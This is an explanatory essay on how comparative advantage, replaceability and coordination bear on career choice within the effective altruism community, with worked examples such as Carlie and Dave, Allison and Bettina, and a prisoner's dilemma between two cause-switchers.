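# Comparative advantage within the effective altruism community as an argument about AI careers

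## From individual impact to the allocation of a whole community

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out which uses of their time and money do the most good, and then act on the answer. Greaves and Pummer (2019), in *Effective altruism*, describe a growing global community whose members organise significant parts of their lives around the idea. Many of them choose their careers this way, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that began in 2012, gives them advice. Its name refers to the rough number of hours in a working life.

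Much of that advice relies on two ideas, cause rankings and personal fit. A cause ranking orders problems by how much good extra work on each would do. 80,000 Hours currently ranks power-seeking AI systems first, above engineered pandemics, factory farming and global health. Personal fit is how productive someone would be in a job compared with the people who usually take it. Together, these ideas seem to imply that people should work on the highest-ranked problem they would be any good at.

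From about 2016, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and other writers in the community argued that judging a career by individual impact leaves out everyone else who is choosing at the same time. Someone might do more good in a job where they are only decent, or on a problem they rank second, if the community as a whole then has better people in each place. For those who thought AI the most important problem, this was a reason to consider working on something else. The argument began as a correction to 80,000 Hours' own earlier advice.

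### Replaceability and earning to give

The early advice relied on replaceability, the idea that the impact of taking a job is only the difference between you and whoever would have taken it otherwise. William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, illustrated it with Sophie, a graduate with two offers. She can work as a charity doctor in the developing world on $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 in a lucrative career and give away two thirds. Suppose she would save ten lives a week as a doctor. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned the post down, a slightly less efficient doctor would fill it and might save nine. Sophie would then make a difference of one life a week. In the lucrative career, whoever took her place would probably give away very little, so most of what she donated would be money that charities would not otherwise receive. This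 reasoning led to the idea of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary.

Replaceability contributed less to MacAskill's conclusion than the nine lives suggest. He guessed that a typical graduate would make forty times as much difference by donating as by working directly. This estimate assumes that the donations pay for two charity workers, that each works for a charity ten times as cost-effective, and that half of what the graduate would have done directly happens anyway (2 × 10 × 2). Without replaceability, donating would still make twenty times as much difference, if the other two numbers are right.

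The argument often reached graduates in a cruder form. In July 2015, in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, Todd admitted that the organisation had at times suggested that direct impact is typically near zero. People had wrongly concluded that a harmful job does no harm because someone else would take it, and that a job at an excellent charity does no good for the same reason. Replaceability implies that true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and half of a large good is still a lot of good. Todd apologised to anyone the advice had put off working at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. He still thought replaceability weakly favoured earning to give, but put more weight on the flexibility of money. That same month, 80,000 Hours stated in the title of another post that only a small proportion of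 people should earn to give long term.

### Amy, Bob and the chain behind them

Todd made a fuller case in 2016, in 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination*. He criticized what he called the single-player approach, which means choosing the best action on the assumption that nobody else will change what they do in response. That assumption can be reasonable. If every other donor in a field gives out of emotional attachment, a newcomer can treat their gifts as fixed and fund the best option left over. But the assumption fails among people who adjust to one another's choices. For instance, many large donors in the community wanted to be the donor of last resort and give only where nobody else would. When several of them do this at once, each waits for the others, and the charity keeps fundraising for money that people were willing to give all along.

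For jobs, the simplest mistake in the single-player calculation is to assume that somebody else will fill the post. Todd (2017), in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, said that charities in the community often had positions they had been trying to fill for a while. Donors had money waiting, so a charity that met a good enough candidate could raise the extra salary. He called this threshold hiring, because charities hire anyone above the bar and a new hire displaces nobody.

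Amy may instead displace someone. Suppose she and Bob are both up for a job, and she is slightly better at it. If Amy takes it, Bob, who also wants to do good, takes a second job, which frees whoever would have had that one for a third, and so on. Todd gave the chain two possible endings. It stops when someone fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, or when someone reaches the best opportunity that nobody had yet taken. So even a fully replaceable Amy adds one person at the community's margin, and there may be a further benefit if the people who move end up in jobs that suit them better. Single-player reasoning leaves out this chain, and so implies that it hardly matters which of them gets the first job and that neither should bother with it.

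In a later and longer article, 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, the same thought appears as a sum. Let V be the value of the opportunity Amy takes, p the chance that Bob would have taken it otherwise, and F the expected value of what he does because she has freed him:

- single-player estimate: V − pV
- community estimate: V − pV + F

If Bob was certain to take the job, the first two terms cancel and Amy's impact is F. In the earlier example, if the runner-up who lost the post to Sophie saves six lives a week in a job nobody else would have filled, the difference Sophie makes rises from one life a week to seven.

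Nearly all of that depends on what the runner-up does next. If he takes a corporate job that does little good, F is close to zero and the old calculation was about right, as Todd accepted. The same is true if he looks for another useful job and can't find one. A subtler problem, raised in *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a post on the EA Forum (the community's discussion site), is that the people further down the chain may care about different causes. Someone who ranks AI far above everything else achieves rather little by their own standards if they take an AI job from an equally good candidate who then moves to an animal charity. The post suggests that this might shift the balance some way back towards earning to give.

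Todd illustrated this with a real chain of job moves. When 80,000 Hours was hiring a researcher, several candidates worried that they would be replaceable and didn't join. Rob Wiblin took the job and was probably better than any of them, so on the single-player view they had been right to stay away. But Wiblin had to leave his post as executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. A colleague then moved half his time to covering that post, which took him away from the Global Priorities Project, and the project had to look for a new director. Todd counted two disruptive transitions that a different hire would have avoided. This is one anecdote, from an employer who wanted people to apply, but the disruption was real and the single-player calculation leaves it out.

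### How much is a hire worth?

To compare direct work with donating, 80,000 Hours asked 12 organisations in the community what yearly donation they would value as much as their most recent hire. The average answer was between $126,000 and $505,000, and the median was between $77,000 and $307,000. Todd called the figures rough and warned that the organisations' answers might be biased upwards. Still, the amounts were far more than most people could donate, and he took them as a sign that these hires were doing more good than they would have done by earning to give. The organisations also tended to say they were shorter of talent than of funds, except for animal charities.

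There are further reasons for a discount. A 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours asked more precisely how much compensation an organisation would need if a typical recent hire had to stop working, for it or for anyone, for three years. The answers raised enough doubt that *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (80,000 Hours, 2019) went through possible explanations. The estimates might be wrong. Hires in the same role might differ greatly in productivity. Keeping someone also saves another hiring round, which is no reason to think a new applicant is worth as much. And some organisations may find money easy to raise, in which case a high figure partly reflects how little an extra dollar is worth to them.

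None of this measures replaceability directly. The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* comes closer, because organisations estimated two values for it. Getting the first-choice candidate instead of the second was worth $88,737 on average for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. Filling the post at all, rather than leaving it empty, was worth $272,222 and $1,450,000. On those averages, the second choice would supply roughly two thirds of the first choice's value. That makes hires somewhat more replaceable than MacAskill's cautious guess of a half implies, and much less replaceable than Sophie.

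### "Talent-constrained"

*Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (Todd, 2015) gave the community the phrase "talent gaps", which many job-seekers took as a promise of work. Richard Ngo wrote in *The career and the community* (2019) that "talent-constrained" had turned out to be very misleading. Talented people, especially recent graduates, had become disillusioned with the movement after failing to get jobs at effective altruism organisations.

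80,000 Hours had by then published a correction. *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (November 2018) said that problem areas are short of specific skills and hardly ever of talent in general. AI was short of people such as machine learning researchers able to do field-defining work, or experts with enough standing to hold influential government positions. A typical application process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, so an organisation three times as keen to hire as usual would still turn most of them away.

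Ngo doubted that "skills" would work any better as a slogan, since credentials and networks matter too. He also blamed much of the problem on the social pull of jobs inside the movement. He had believed that getting into AI safety would be easy, an idea he couldn't trace to any 80,000 Hours article and had mostly absorbed from other students. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that she also met people with the opposite problem, who thought the field too competitive to try but excelled once somebody pushed them. The complaint continued after the correction, and in a February 2026 discussion titled *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a commenter, NickLaing, asked whether the field needed more people yet or more jobs first.

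The two halves of Todd's argument apply to different people. Threshold hiring applies to the rare candidate whose skills an organisation has failed to find anywhere else. A capable generalist competes with many similar applicants, so the impact of taking the job depends on whether the person they displace finds something useful to do.

### The portfolio approach

If each choice sets off others, then asking which job is best with everybody else held still is the wrong place to start. 80,000 Hours' replacement is the portfolio approach, a name it credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt. 80,000 Hours gives three steps:

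1. List the best opportunities open to the community as a whole, meaning everything good enough to clear a common bar.
2. Work out the ideal allocation of people over those opportunities.
3. Ask what you can do to move the community towards that allocation over the coming years.

Todd had already done this on the scale of two people. When 80,000 Hours was starting out, he and a colleague, Matt, both considered working there. Matt could earn much more, so he earned to give and became one of the largest early donors, while Todd ran the organisation. If both had earned to give, they would have had nothing to fund, and the organisation would have struggled for money if both had worked there.

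With thousands of people, the second step is guesswork, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. It roughly estimated that even if everybody agreed on the cause ranking, only about 40% of the community should work in the top area. One reason is diminishing returns: the first $10 million for AI alignment research probably does more than an increase from $100 million to $110 million. The third step asks people to weigh their personal fit alongside their comparative advantage, which depends on how good they are at each job relative to other members. How much weight comparative advantage deserves depends on responsiveness, meaning how much other members actually change their plans. If nobody would change plans, the best choice is the same as in the single-player case.

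### Is the whole approach too individualistic?

Critics outside the movement had made a broader version of Todd's complaint. Amia Srinivasan, a philosopher who reviewed MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* in the London Review of Books, called effective altruism "profoundly individualistic". She wrote that its followers assume in their calculations that everyone else will carry on as usual, and never ask what a community, a class or a state should do.

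Jeff McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, thought this was exactly right. "I am neither a community nor a state," he wrote; he can determine only what he will do, though he may choose to work on changing institutions. He thought some people should take direct action and others should work for reform, and he compared the critics to someone who condemns a doctor for treating the victims of a war instead of removing its causes. Todd agreed with him on the principle and with Srinivasan about the bias. McMahan held that individuals must decide given what others will in fact do, but Todd pointed out that what Bob will do depends on Amy.

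Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, thought McMahan's reply conceded too much. Her November 2017 talk, *Doing good together: Collectivism vs. coordination*, argues that thinking about individuals doesn't mean missing the case for political change. She imagined a supermarket that orders 25 more chickens, and so has 25 more killed, each time it sells its 25th. Most shoppers who buy a chicken cause no deaths. But a shopper doesn't know where in the count she stands, so she faces a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, and the expected harm is 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken, the same as if she had bought it at the farm. Joining a mass demonstration is similar, because nobody knows which marcher will make the difference, and each can have a real expected effect. A marcher could rule out having an effect only if she knew both what turnout would change the outcome and how many others would turn up, which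 Greaves found completely implausible for a case like the 1963 march on Washington. Greaves did not object to coordination, since talking to like-minded people and making joint plans is itself something an individual can do, and it may well be the best thing.

Expected value can account for uncertainty about where the threshold is, but it helps less when everyone correctly predicts that nobody else will try. Todd had connected Srinivasan's criticism with the stag hunt, a puzzle from game theory in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only rabbits alone. A hunter who expects the other to go after rabbits is reasoning correctly if she does the same. Todd doubted that this was a pressing problem for the community, since hunters who can talk will both choose the stag. He thought the danger was that a stag might go unnoticed, so he wanted more research into large-scale changes.

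## How comparative advantage assigns people to jobs

The usual rule for dividing work within a community comes from economics, and says that people should do the work for which they give up the least of something else. Cotton-Barratt (2016) explained this in a talk using Harry, Hermione and Ron from the Harry Potter books, dividing research, potion-making and wand work between them. Hermione is the best at all three but doesn't have time to do them all. Harry is not so bad at potions and nobody else is good at research, so Hermione should probably do the research.

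Comparative advantage is harder to define precisely with numbers. 80,000 Hours tried to do so in *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018), using two imaginary people, Carlie and Dave. It published the article as research notes and was unsure even how best to define the terms.

### One research post and one outreach post

Carlie and Dave can each do research or outreach, and would produce these units of impact:

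| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If each job has room for both of them, each can choose without considering the other. Both should do outreach, which produces 7 + 4 = 11.

Now suppose there is one post of each kind, and a second person in the same role adds nothing. Two arrangements make use of them both:

- Carlie in outreach and Dave in research: 7 + 1 = 8
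- Carlie in research and Dave in outreach: 2 + 4 = 6

So Dave should do research, because he produces only 3 units less there than in outreach, while Carlie would produce 5 units less. This holds even though Dave would produce four times as much in outreach and Carlie is the better researcher. Dave's personal fit is also worse in research, where he is 50% as productive as Carlie, compared with 57% in outreach.

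80,000 Hours calls outreach Dave's single-player advantage, the job in which he would have the most impact if he ignored coordination. It calls research his comparative advantage, the job in which he does the most good once he takes coordination into account. The single post is a crude way to represent diminishing returns, but small organisations do hire somewhat like this. A research group that can afford three people may want an economist, a biologist and a psychologist before a second economist.

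### Thirty donors and thirty direct workers

People may also need to split between two kinds of work because each kind depends on the other. The article's other main example, which uses new numbers, has 30 Carlies and 30 Daves. Each person can work directly for a charity or earn to give, and a charity needs $2 to employ one person.

| Person | Units of value from direct work | Donations from earning to give |
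|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 3 | $4 |
| Dave | 1 | $2 |

If all the Daves earn to give, they raise $60, which pays for all 30 Carlies to do direct work and produces 90 units of value. If 20 Carlies earn to give instead, they raise $80, enough to employ the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves, who produce 30 + 30 = 60 units. No other split produces more than 90 units, so the Daves should be the donors, even though each of them gives half as much as a Carlie would.

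### Ratios and differences

Only the earning-to-give example is comparative advantage in the sense economists took from David Ricardo, though both examples look like applications of the same principle. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo imagined England and Portugal each making cloth and wine. A unit of cloth takes a year's labour from 100 men in England and 90 in Portugal, and a unit of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs less labour for both, yet it gains by making wine and buying English cloth. The labour that makes a unit of cloth could instead make 90/80 = 1.125 units of wine in Portugal, but only 100/120 = 0.83 in England. England gives up less wine for its cloth, so it should make the cloth.

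Ricardo compares ratios. By that test, Dave is the outreach specialist in the one-post example, because he gives up 4/1 = 4 units of outreach for each unit of research, while Carlie gives up 7/2 = 3.5. Carlie therefore has the comparative advantage in research. 80,000 Hours reaches the opposite answer because it compares differences, 7 − 2 = 5 for Carlie and 4 − 1 = 3 for Dave.

Both calculations are correct, but they apply to different kinds of scarcity. Suppose a larger community has many Carlies in outreach, many Daves in research, and no limit on the number of posts in either job. If two Daves move into outreach and one Carlie moves into research, research output stays the same (−2 + 2) and outreach output rises by one (+8 − 7). This change replaces two researchers with one, so the community can't make it if the number of posts in each job is fixed.

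Economists have separate models for cases where the number of people in each job is fixed. In *Distribution of Ability and Earnings in a Hierarchical Job Assignment Model*, Costrell and Loury (2004) studied workplaces that must fill their jobs in set proportions, such as one electrician to one helper. They called this "very different from a comparative advantage model", since such models typically don't limit the proportions. In their model, the ablest people should do the jobs in which ability makes the most difference. This explains well why Carlie belongs in outreach, where having her instead of Dave adds 3 units, compared with 1 in research. She would still belong there if Dave were exactly half as good as her at both jobs, so that neither had a comparative advantage in Ricardo's sense. With Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, they would produce 7 + 1 = 8 units, compared with 2 +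 3.5 = 5.5 if they swapped jobs.

80,000 Hours' definition is broad enough to cover all of this. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours gives Carlie and Dave identical skills, 2 in research and 7 in outreach, and still counts this as a case where comparative advantage matters, because one of them should do research. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage*, an entry in an online glossary, uses the standard definition, based on opportunity cost, and lists the 80,000 Hours article as further reading. Readers of both would have found the same term used for two different ideas.

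The earning-to-give example passes Ricardo's test. A unit of direct work costs a Carlie about $1.33 in lost donations and costs a Dave $2. The comparison has to use ratios because nobody can subtract dollars from units of value.

The difference also affects the article's appendix, which replaces the single posts with more realistic formulas. In these formulas, value depends on R, the total research that Carlie and Dave produce, and O, their total outreach. The appendix also changes Dave's outreach from 4 to 3 without a note. The last column below is a calculation from the original figure of 4.

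| Value produced | Carlie in outreach, Dave in research | Swapped, Dave's outreach = 3 | Swapped, Dave's outreach = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √R + √O (diminishing returns) | 3.65 | 3.15 | 3.41 |
| R × O (complementary work) | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| √R × √O (both) | 2.65 | 2.45 | 2.83 |

If Dave's research figure is 3, his ratio of research to outreach is 3/1, below Carlie's 3.5, so ratios and differences agree and Carlie should do research under all three formulas. If the figure is 4, as in the article's main text, Dave should do research instead under any formula that multiplies research by outreach, because 2 × 4 is greater than 7 × 1, which is equivalent to 4/1 being greater than 7/2. The appendix's broader point still holds, since someone has to take the job in which they would produce less, but in that case it is Carlie rather than Dave.

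### Does anyone need to compare themselves with others?

In April 2018, a few months before the article came out, the EA Forum post *Comparative advantage in the talent market* urged members to think more about comparative advantage. One commenter worried that the post misapplied the concept. The commenter wrote that people who share the same values should each do "whatever they have an absolute advantage at", allowing for marginal effects. On this view, someone who would have more impact in research than in operations should do research, even if the community already has many researchers and few operations staff. A shortage of operations staff matters only because it suggests that operations work does more good than it seemed to.

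A commenter in the thread added that examples with one post of each kind are misleading, because the value of another hire falls to zero only where there are very few jobs. If a community with 99 operations staff hires a hundredth, the new hire helps it do important tasks slightly better and complete some minor ones that would otherwise be left undone. The next hire has a similar effect. 80,000 Hours admitted it was unsure about this, because in a large population each hire only slightly reduces the value of the next, so comparative advantage might matter mostly in small groups and teams.

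Some algebra shows how far the objection goes. Let r and o be the amounts someone would produce in research and in outreach. Let v_R and v_O be the marginal values, meaning the good done by one more unit of each, given how much is already being done. In a large community one person's choice barely changes these values, so she does v_R × r of good in research and v_O × o in outreach. She should choose research when

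r / o > v_O / v_R

The left side depends only on her own abilities, and the right side is the same for everybody. If all members follow the rule, those whose ratio is above the threshold do research and those below it do outreach. They reach Ricardo's allocation without knowing anything about one another's talents.

To check this with Carlie and Dave, suppose a unit of research is worth 3.75 units of outreach. Carlie's research is then worth 2 × 3.75 = 7.5 units of outreach, more than the 7 she could produce directly, so she chooses research. Dave's research is worth 3.75, less than the 4 he could produce directly, so he chooses outreach. If a unit of research were worth only 3 units of outreach, both would choose outreach, and if it were worth 5, both would choose research.

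The commenter was therefore right about how an individual in a large community can decide, but people still end up sorted by comparative advantage. "Absolute advantage" is also a misleading name for what the individual looks at, because someone twice as good as Carlie at both jobs has the same ratio as Carlie and belongs in the same job.

The same reasoning works for earning to give if m is the good done by one more dollar. A Carlie in direct work produces 3 units and uses up $2, so she does 3 − 2m of good, compared with 4m as a donor. She should work directly if m is below 1/2, while a Dave should do so only if m is below 1/4. If m is between 1/4 and 1/2, each of them makes the right choice alone. 80,000 Hours was in effect looking for this exchange rate when it asked organisations what donation they would trade for a recent hire.

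### When marginal reasoning goes wrong

All of this assumes that people have the marginal values right. In trade, prices supply those values, so a British manufacturer who finds cloth more profitable than wine doesn't need to know anything about Portuguese vineyards. Charities have no such prices, as 80,000 Hours pointed out, so people have to estimate the values.

It is easy to mistake the size of a problem for the marginal value of working on it. Cotton-Barratt compared doing good to mining for gold, with one small deposit that is easy to dig out and a much larger one that is harder to reach. It may be best to send the first person to the small deposit and the next ten to the large one. Someone who knows only which deposit is bigger can't tell where an eleventh or twelfth miner should go.

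Fixed posts cause a different problem, which remains in a larger community. With 100 Carlies, 100 Daves and 100 posts of each kind, the total is 800 if the Carlies do outreach and the Daves do research, and 600 if they swap. Individuals can still choose well, but each post needs its own price. *Koopmans & Beckmann* (Heckman, 2023), lecture notes on matching one worker to each job, shows that the right prices let each party choose separately and still arrive at the best overall assignment. In the one-post example, any charge between 3 and 5 units for taking the outreach post works. At a charge of 4, Carlie still prefers outreach (7 − 4 beats 2) and Dave prefers research (1 beats 4 − 4). The charge represents what somebody else could have added in the same post. *The Nonatomic Assignment Model* (Gretsky, Ostroy and Zame, 1992) proves that best assignments also correspond to market equilibria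 with a continuum of people and positions, the mathematical version of a very large community.

Without the charge, two sensible people can get stuck in the wrong jobs. If Dave has already taken the outreach post, Carlie's best option is research, since 2 units are better than none. The total is then 6 instead of a possible 8, and neither can raise it by moving alone. They would gain by swapping, even though they have the same values and neither has made a mistake given what the other is doing. This contradicts the commenter's claim that two people with the same values can gain from a trade only if one of them was making a mistake.

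The right calculation depends on how an employer hires. If it hires everyone who meets a set standard, the number of posts doesn't limit hiring, and the ratio rule is about right. But when dozens of people apply for one vacancy, each applicant has to consider who would otherwise get it.

With increasing returns, the marginal rule can keep people in the wrong jobs even when everyone's marginal values are correct. Under the appendix's formula for this case, R² + O², a thousand Carlies would produce 2,000² = 4 million units if they all did research and 7,000² = 49 million if they all did outreach. But the first Carlie to switch from research would lower the total by nearly 8,000, so nobody following the marginal rule would go first, and they would have to move together.

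### Relative fit and its limits

80,000 Hours' practical advice was more cautious than its examples. It told readers to start from their single-player advantage and adjust it only as far as they had good evidence about other people. To judge personal fit, you need to know roughly where you stand among people in a field. Comparative advantage also depends on how good other members of the community would be at each of your options, which hardly anyone knows.

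A person's comparative advantage is most likely to differ from the job they do best when their community's skills don't match its needs. Suppose a community needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff, but 70% of its members are better suited to research. Then 20% of its members should do operations even though they are better suited to research. They should be the people who give up the least research for each unit of operations work, and some of them may be very good researchers.

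80,000 Hours added relative fit to its career advice, meaning how good someone would be at a job compared with other members of the community. A person who is analytical by ordinary standards may not stand out in a group full of mathematicians and philosophers. Similarly, high earning potential alone does not mean that someone should earn to give, because some people already in direct work could have donated over $500,000 a year. People can also make the opposite mistake and underrate their relative fit, because they tend to compare themselves with their friends, who may all be unusually good at something the wider community is short of.

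The article combines the factors in a formula that it calls very rough. In letters, it is

long-term impact = (C + I) × (P + F)

where C is the career capital a role could bring, I is the role's potential impact, P is personal fit and F is relative fit. Career capital is the skills, connections and reputation that help someone do more good later. Personal fit stays in the formula partly because people who suit a job build more career capital and are more likely to stick with it, and partly because other members won't fully adjust to what one person does.

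The formula doesn't easily reproduce the article's conclusion that Dave should do research. Outreach is the higher-impact role, and Dave compares better with Carlie in outreach than in research, so the formula favours outreach unless research offers much more career capital. Otherwise, it favours research only if "role impact" already accounts for Carlie having filled the outreach post, in which case relative fit no longer affects the choice.

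The article's questions for hiring managers are more useful. An applicant can ask how much impact they would have in the role, how much the next-best candidate would have, and what the other candidates would do if they weren't hired. As a first pass, 80,000 Hours suggested taking the job where your lead over the next-best person is largest. This gives the right answer in the one-post example, because Carlie's lead is larger in outreach and Dave is less far behind in research.

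Ben West was more sceptical of the concept. In *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* (2022), he described talking to prospective employees of the Centre for Effective Altruism who reasoned roughly that they were the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure database and no effective altruism organisation needed that done, so their comparative advantage was to stay where they were. West replied that they had considered the supply of labour but not the demand for it. The world may need a 40th-percentile graphic designer at one organisation more than a 99.999th-percentile database optimiser at another. In the rule above, even a very large o matters little if v_O is close to zero.

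West thought people could apply the theory directly when two friends are considering the same two jobs, nobody else is a candidate, and each employer can hire only one of them. Carlie and Dave are in almost exactly this situation, but West considered it rare. In other cases, West had seen the theory mislead people more often than it helped them. This is one recruiter's impression, but it is easy to follow West's recommendation to apply and leave the comparison to the hiring manager, who can see the other applicants.

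MacAskill raised a different worry in a comment on Ben Kuhn's blog post *Some stories about comparative advantage*. He agreed that people don't seem to apply the idea well, and warned that thinking this way can encourage a "fixed mindset". He wrote that starting non-profits certainly wasn't his or Toby Ord's comparative advantage in 2009, but he was glad they had done it anyway. The examples treat each person's abilities as fixed numbers, but people get better at jobs by doing them.

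Jay Bailey, a software engineer, wrote one of the replies to West. Bailey felt more skilled at engineering than at writing, but had had little luck applying for engineering jobs at effective altruism organisations and kept winning small prizes in the community's writing contests. Bailey thought the community might already have plenty of strong engineers and be shorter of writers. The lesson Bailey drew was to "apply for things, pay attention to what happens".

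## Working on a cause one ranks lower

Carlie and Dave agree about what counts as impact, but members of the effective altruism community often disagree about it. One may rank AI risk first and another factory farming. In *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, forum user D_M_x, whom a commenter calls Denise, argued that members should be willing to work on causes they rank lower, or even find unconvincing, if that is where they have a comparative advantage. Denise called this talent trading.

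### Allison and Bettina

In Denise's example, Allison thinks animal suffering is the most important problem. She has a PhD in machine learning and a background in policy, so she would suit AI safety research or AI policy, but the arguments about the danger of advanced AI haven't really convinced her. Bettina trained in economics and used to be a farm animal activist, but now thinks AI is vastly more important. Each could find acceptable work on her favourite cause, but Denise argued that they would achieve much more by working on each other's, however valuable each cause really is.

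Some invented numbers show why:

| Person | AI work | Animal work |
|---|---|---|
| Allison | 10 | 4 |
| Bettina | 3 | 9 |

If both follow their own rankings, they produce 3 units of AI work and 4 of animal work. If they swap, they produce 10 and 9, and neither has to change her ranking. Allison gets more than twice as much animal work as she would have done herself, and Bettina gets more than three times as much AI work.

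Comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee that both people gain from a swap. Suppose Allison could produce 12 units of animal work. She would still have the comparative advantage in AI by Ricardo's test (10/12 against 3/9), but a swap would cut animal work from 12 units to 9, so she would have no reason to agree. Both could still gain if Allison split her time equally and Bettina moved to animal work, which would produce 6 + 9 = 15 units of animal work and 5 of AI work, but few careers can be split this way. A full swap works for both only if Allison is better at AI work and Bettina is better at animal work. One commenter made a similar point about fairness, saying it would be hard to call the trade fair if Allison had a degree from Oxford and Bettina had one from a community college.

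The swap is a kind of moral trade, which Ord defined in *Moral Trade* (2015) as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In Ord's main example, Victoria, who cares most about animals, agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul, who cares about poverty, becomes a vegetarian. Each gets something they value for a small sacrifice. Allison and Bettina also differ in their skills, but their disagreement about causes leads each towards the job she is worse at. Part of that disagreement is about facts, since Allison doubts that AI is so dangerous. This doesn't matter much for the trade because, as Ord pointed out, people with different beliefs can also gain from trading, and much of the stock market depends on such trades.

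### "People wouldn't be motivated enough"

Denise had often heard the objection that people won't excel at a job unless they think it is the best thing they can do, and replied that many community members had already switched causes at least once, so their motivation must be fairly malleable. Denise didn't feel very motivated to work on animal suffering, but thought watching videos of factory farms would probably change that. Denise added that people would talk more about how to change motivation if it were the real obstacle.

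A commenter who had worked in public health was less hopeful, having struggled with motivation there despite thinking the work valuable. The commenter also argued that people are right to be wary of adopting a belief because it would be useful, since the habit could spread to questions where they need to be accurate. Changing one's attitude to a kind of work, for example by learning to enjoy operations, seemed safer to the commenter.

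Another commenter thought this was mostly a problem for researchers, whose job is partly to refine their beliefs about the cause. Someone in operations or software, they said, could do excellent work without a strong view about which cause is best. The first commenter replied by quoting Tanya Singh, a colleague in operations, who said that sharing an organisation's values had made a big difference to how she approached her work.

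These individual experiences don't show how much output a reluctant worker loses. In the example, the swap would still produce more of both kinds of work if Allison and Bettina each lost half their output. They would produce 5 units of AI work and 4.5 of animal work, compared with 3 and 4 without trading.

### "People don't do that"

Denise took more seriously the second objection, that members see others staying with the causes they like and do the same, so the pattern continues. Denise wanted a norm of admiring people who work on a cause other than their top choice. According to Denise, a fair number of people already did this quietly and could help by saying so.

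Members could also arrange explicit trades, much as donors look for someone to swap donations with. Denise admitted that trading places would probably be impractical in most cases, and suggested finding a donor instead. If Allison moves to AI, a donor who wants her there could give money to an animal charity to make up for her leaving. Ord discussed similar side payments, in which one person redirects some donations to the other's preferred charity.

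A commenter asked how the payments would work. If the donor pays monthly and then changes their mind, Allison is in an awkward position. If the donor pays once, nothing keeps Allison in the job. The commenter suggested that Allison instead ask her employer, for example the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for a higher salary and give the extra to an animal charity. She would be earning to give by doing AI safety research. This arrangement doesn't require Bettina, and Allison can leave if the money stops, but the employer has to think she is worth the higher salary.

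Denise also acknowledged that people's talents, motivations and values are correlated, which limits how often the argument applies. People who study machine learning, for example, may be more likely to care about AI.

### Ann, Ben and the prisoner's dilemma

A physician who was considering retraining for AI safety made a sharper objection in the comments on Todd's 2017 talk. In the commenter's example, Ann has the skills and contacts to work on cause X, but thinks cause Y is 1,000 times as urgent. Ben is well placed to work on Y, but thinks X is 1,000 times as urgent. Each could retrain, at some sacrifice. The commenter agreed that a norm of following comparative advantage would serve them both, but doubted that it was good advice for Ann. There will rarely be a Ben considering the opposite move, and Ann probably won't know him if there is, so her staying in X won't cause anyone to stay in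 Y.

To see the problem in numbers, suppose that each would produce 10 units in the cause they know and 2 in the other. Ann counts a unit of X as 1 and a unit of Y as 1,000. By her values, the possible outcomes are:

| | Ben stays in Y | Ben switches to X |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays in X | 10 + 10,000 = 10,010 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Ann switches to Y | 2,000 + 10,000 = 12,000 | 2,000 + 2 = 2,002 |

Ann gains 1,990 by switching, whatever Ben does. Ben faces the same numbers by his own values, so he should switch too. They then end up with 2,002 each, when they would have had 10,010 each if both had stayed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners who each do better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but would both be better off if both kept silent.

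The dilemma arises only if Ann and Ben disagree strongly enough. If Ann thought Y was 3 times as urgent as X, she would do 10 units of good by staying and 2 × 3 = 6 by switching, so she would stay even without a deal. Without a deal, she should switch only if she thinks Y is more than 5 times as urgent as X, because she is 5 times as productive in X.

A ratio of 1,000 also requires a lot of confidence. The commenter imagined Ann saying that she had already taken moral uncertainty into account. But suppose she started with 1,000 and then gave Ben's view a one-in-six chance of being right. If the units on the two views are comparable, a unit of Y would be worth about 833 on average and a unit of X about 167. The ratio would fall just below 5, so Ann should stay where she is.

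### How responsive is the community?

A reply agreed with most of the physician's comment, saying that comparative advantage matters only as far as the community is responsive and shares the person's values.

80,000 Hours wrote that responsiveness depends on several things. Information about what the community needs has to spread, for instance through word of mouth, surveys or hiring managers. People have to act on it, which they won't do if they care more about personal satisfaction. They also have to agree to some extent about what is best, because people who radically disagree will probably ignore one another's choices. 80,000 Hours thought the community was at least somewhat responsive, since people eventually find out which roles are understaffed and some members are willing to fill them.

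The need for agreement complicates talent trading, because people gain most from trading across causes when they disagree strongly, and people who disagree strongly are the least likely to respond to each other without an explicit deal.

On Ann's numbers, she loses 1,990 by staying and gains 9,998 if Ben stays. She should therefore stay if doing so raises the chance that he stays by more than about 20 percentage points. This threshold would hardly change if she thought Y was a million times as urgent, because she is giving up 2 units of her own work on Y for a better chance of keeping Ben's 10. Her expected gain would also roughly equal her loss if her example made each of 40 people like Ben half a percentage point more likely to stay. The physician couldn't see how one person's decision could affect the norm at all.

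The physician saw one exception. If the community grew a lot and the norm caught on, enough newcomers with the right skills might move into Y that it was no longer much more urgent than X. In that case, Ann might do better to stay in X from the start. The physician thought this scenario too uncertain to give it much weight.

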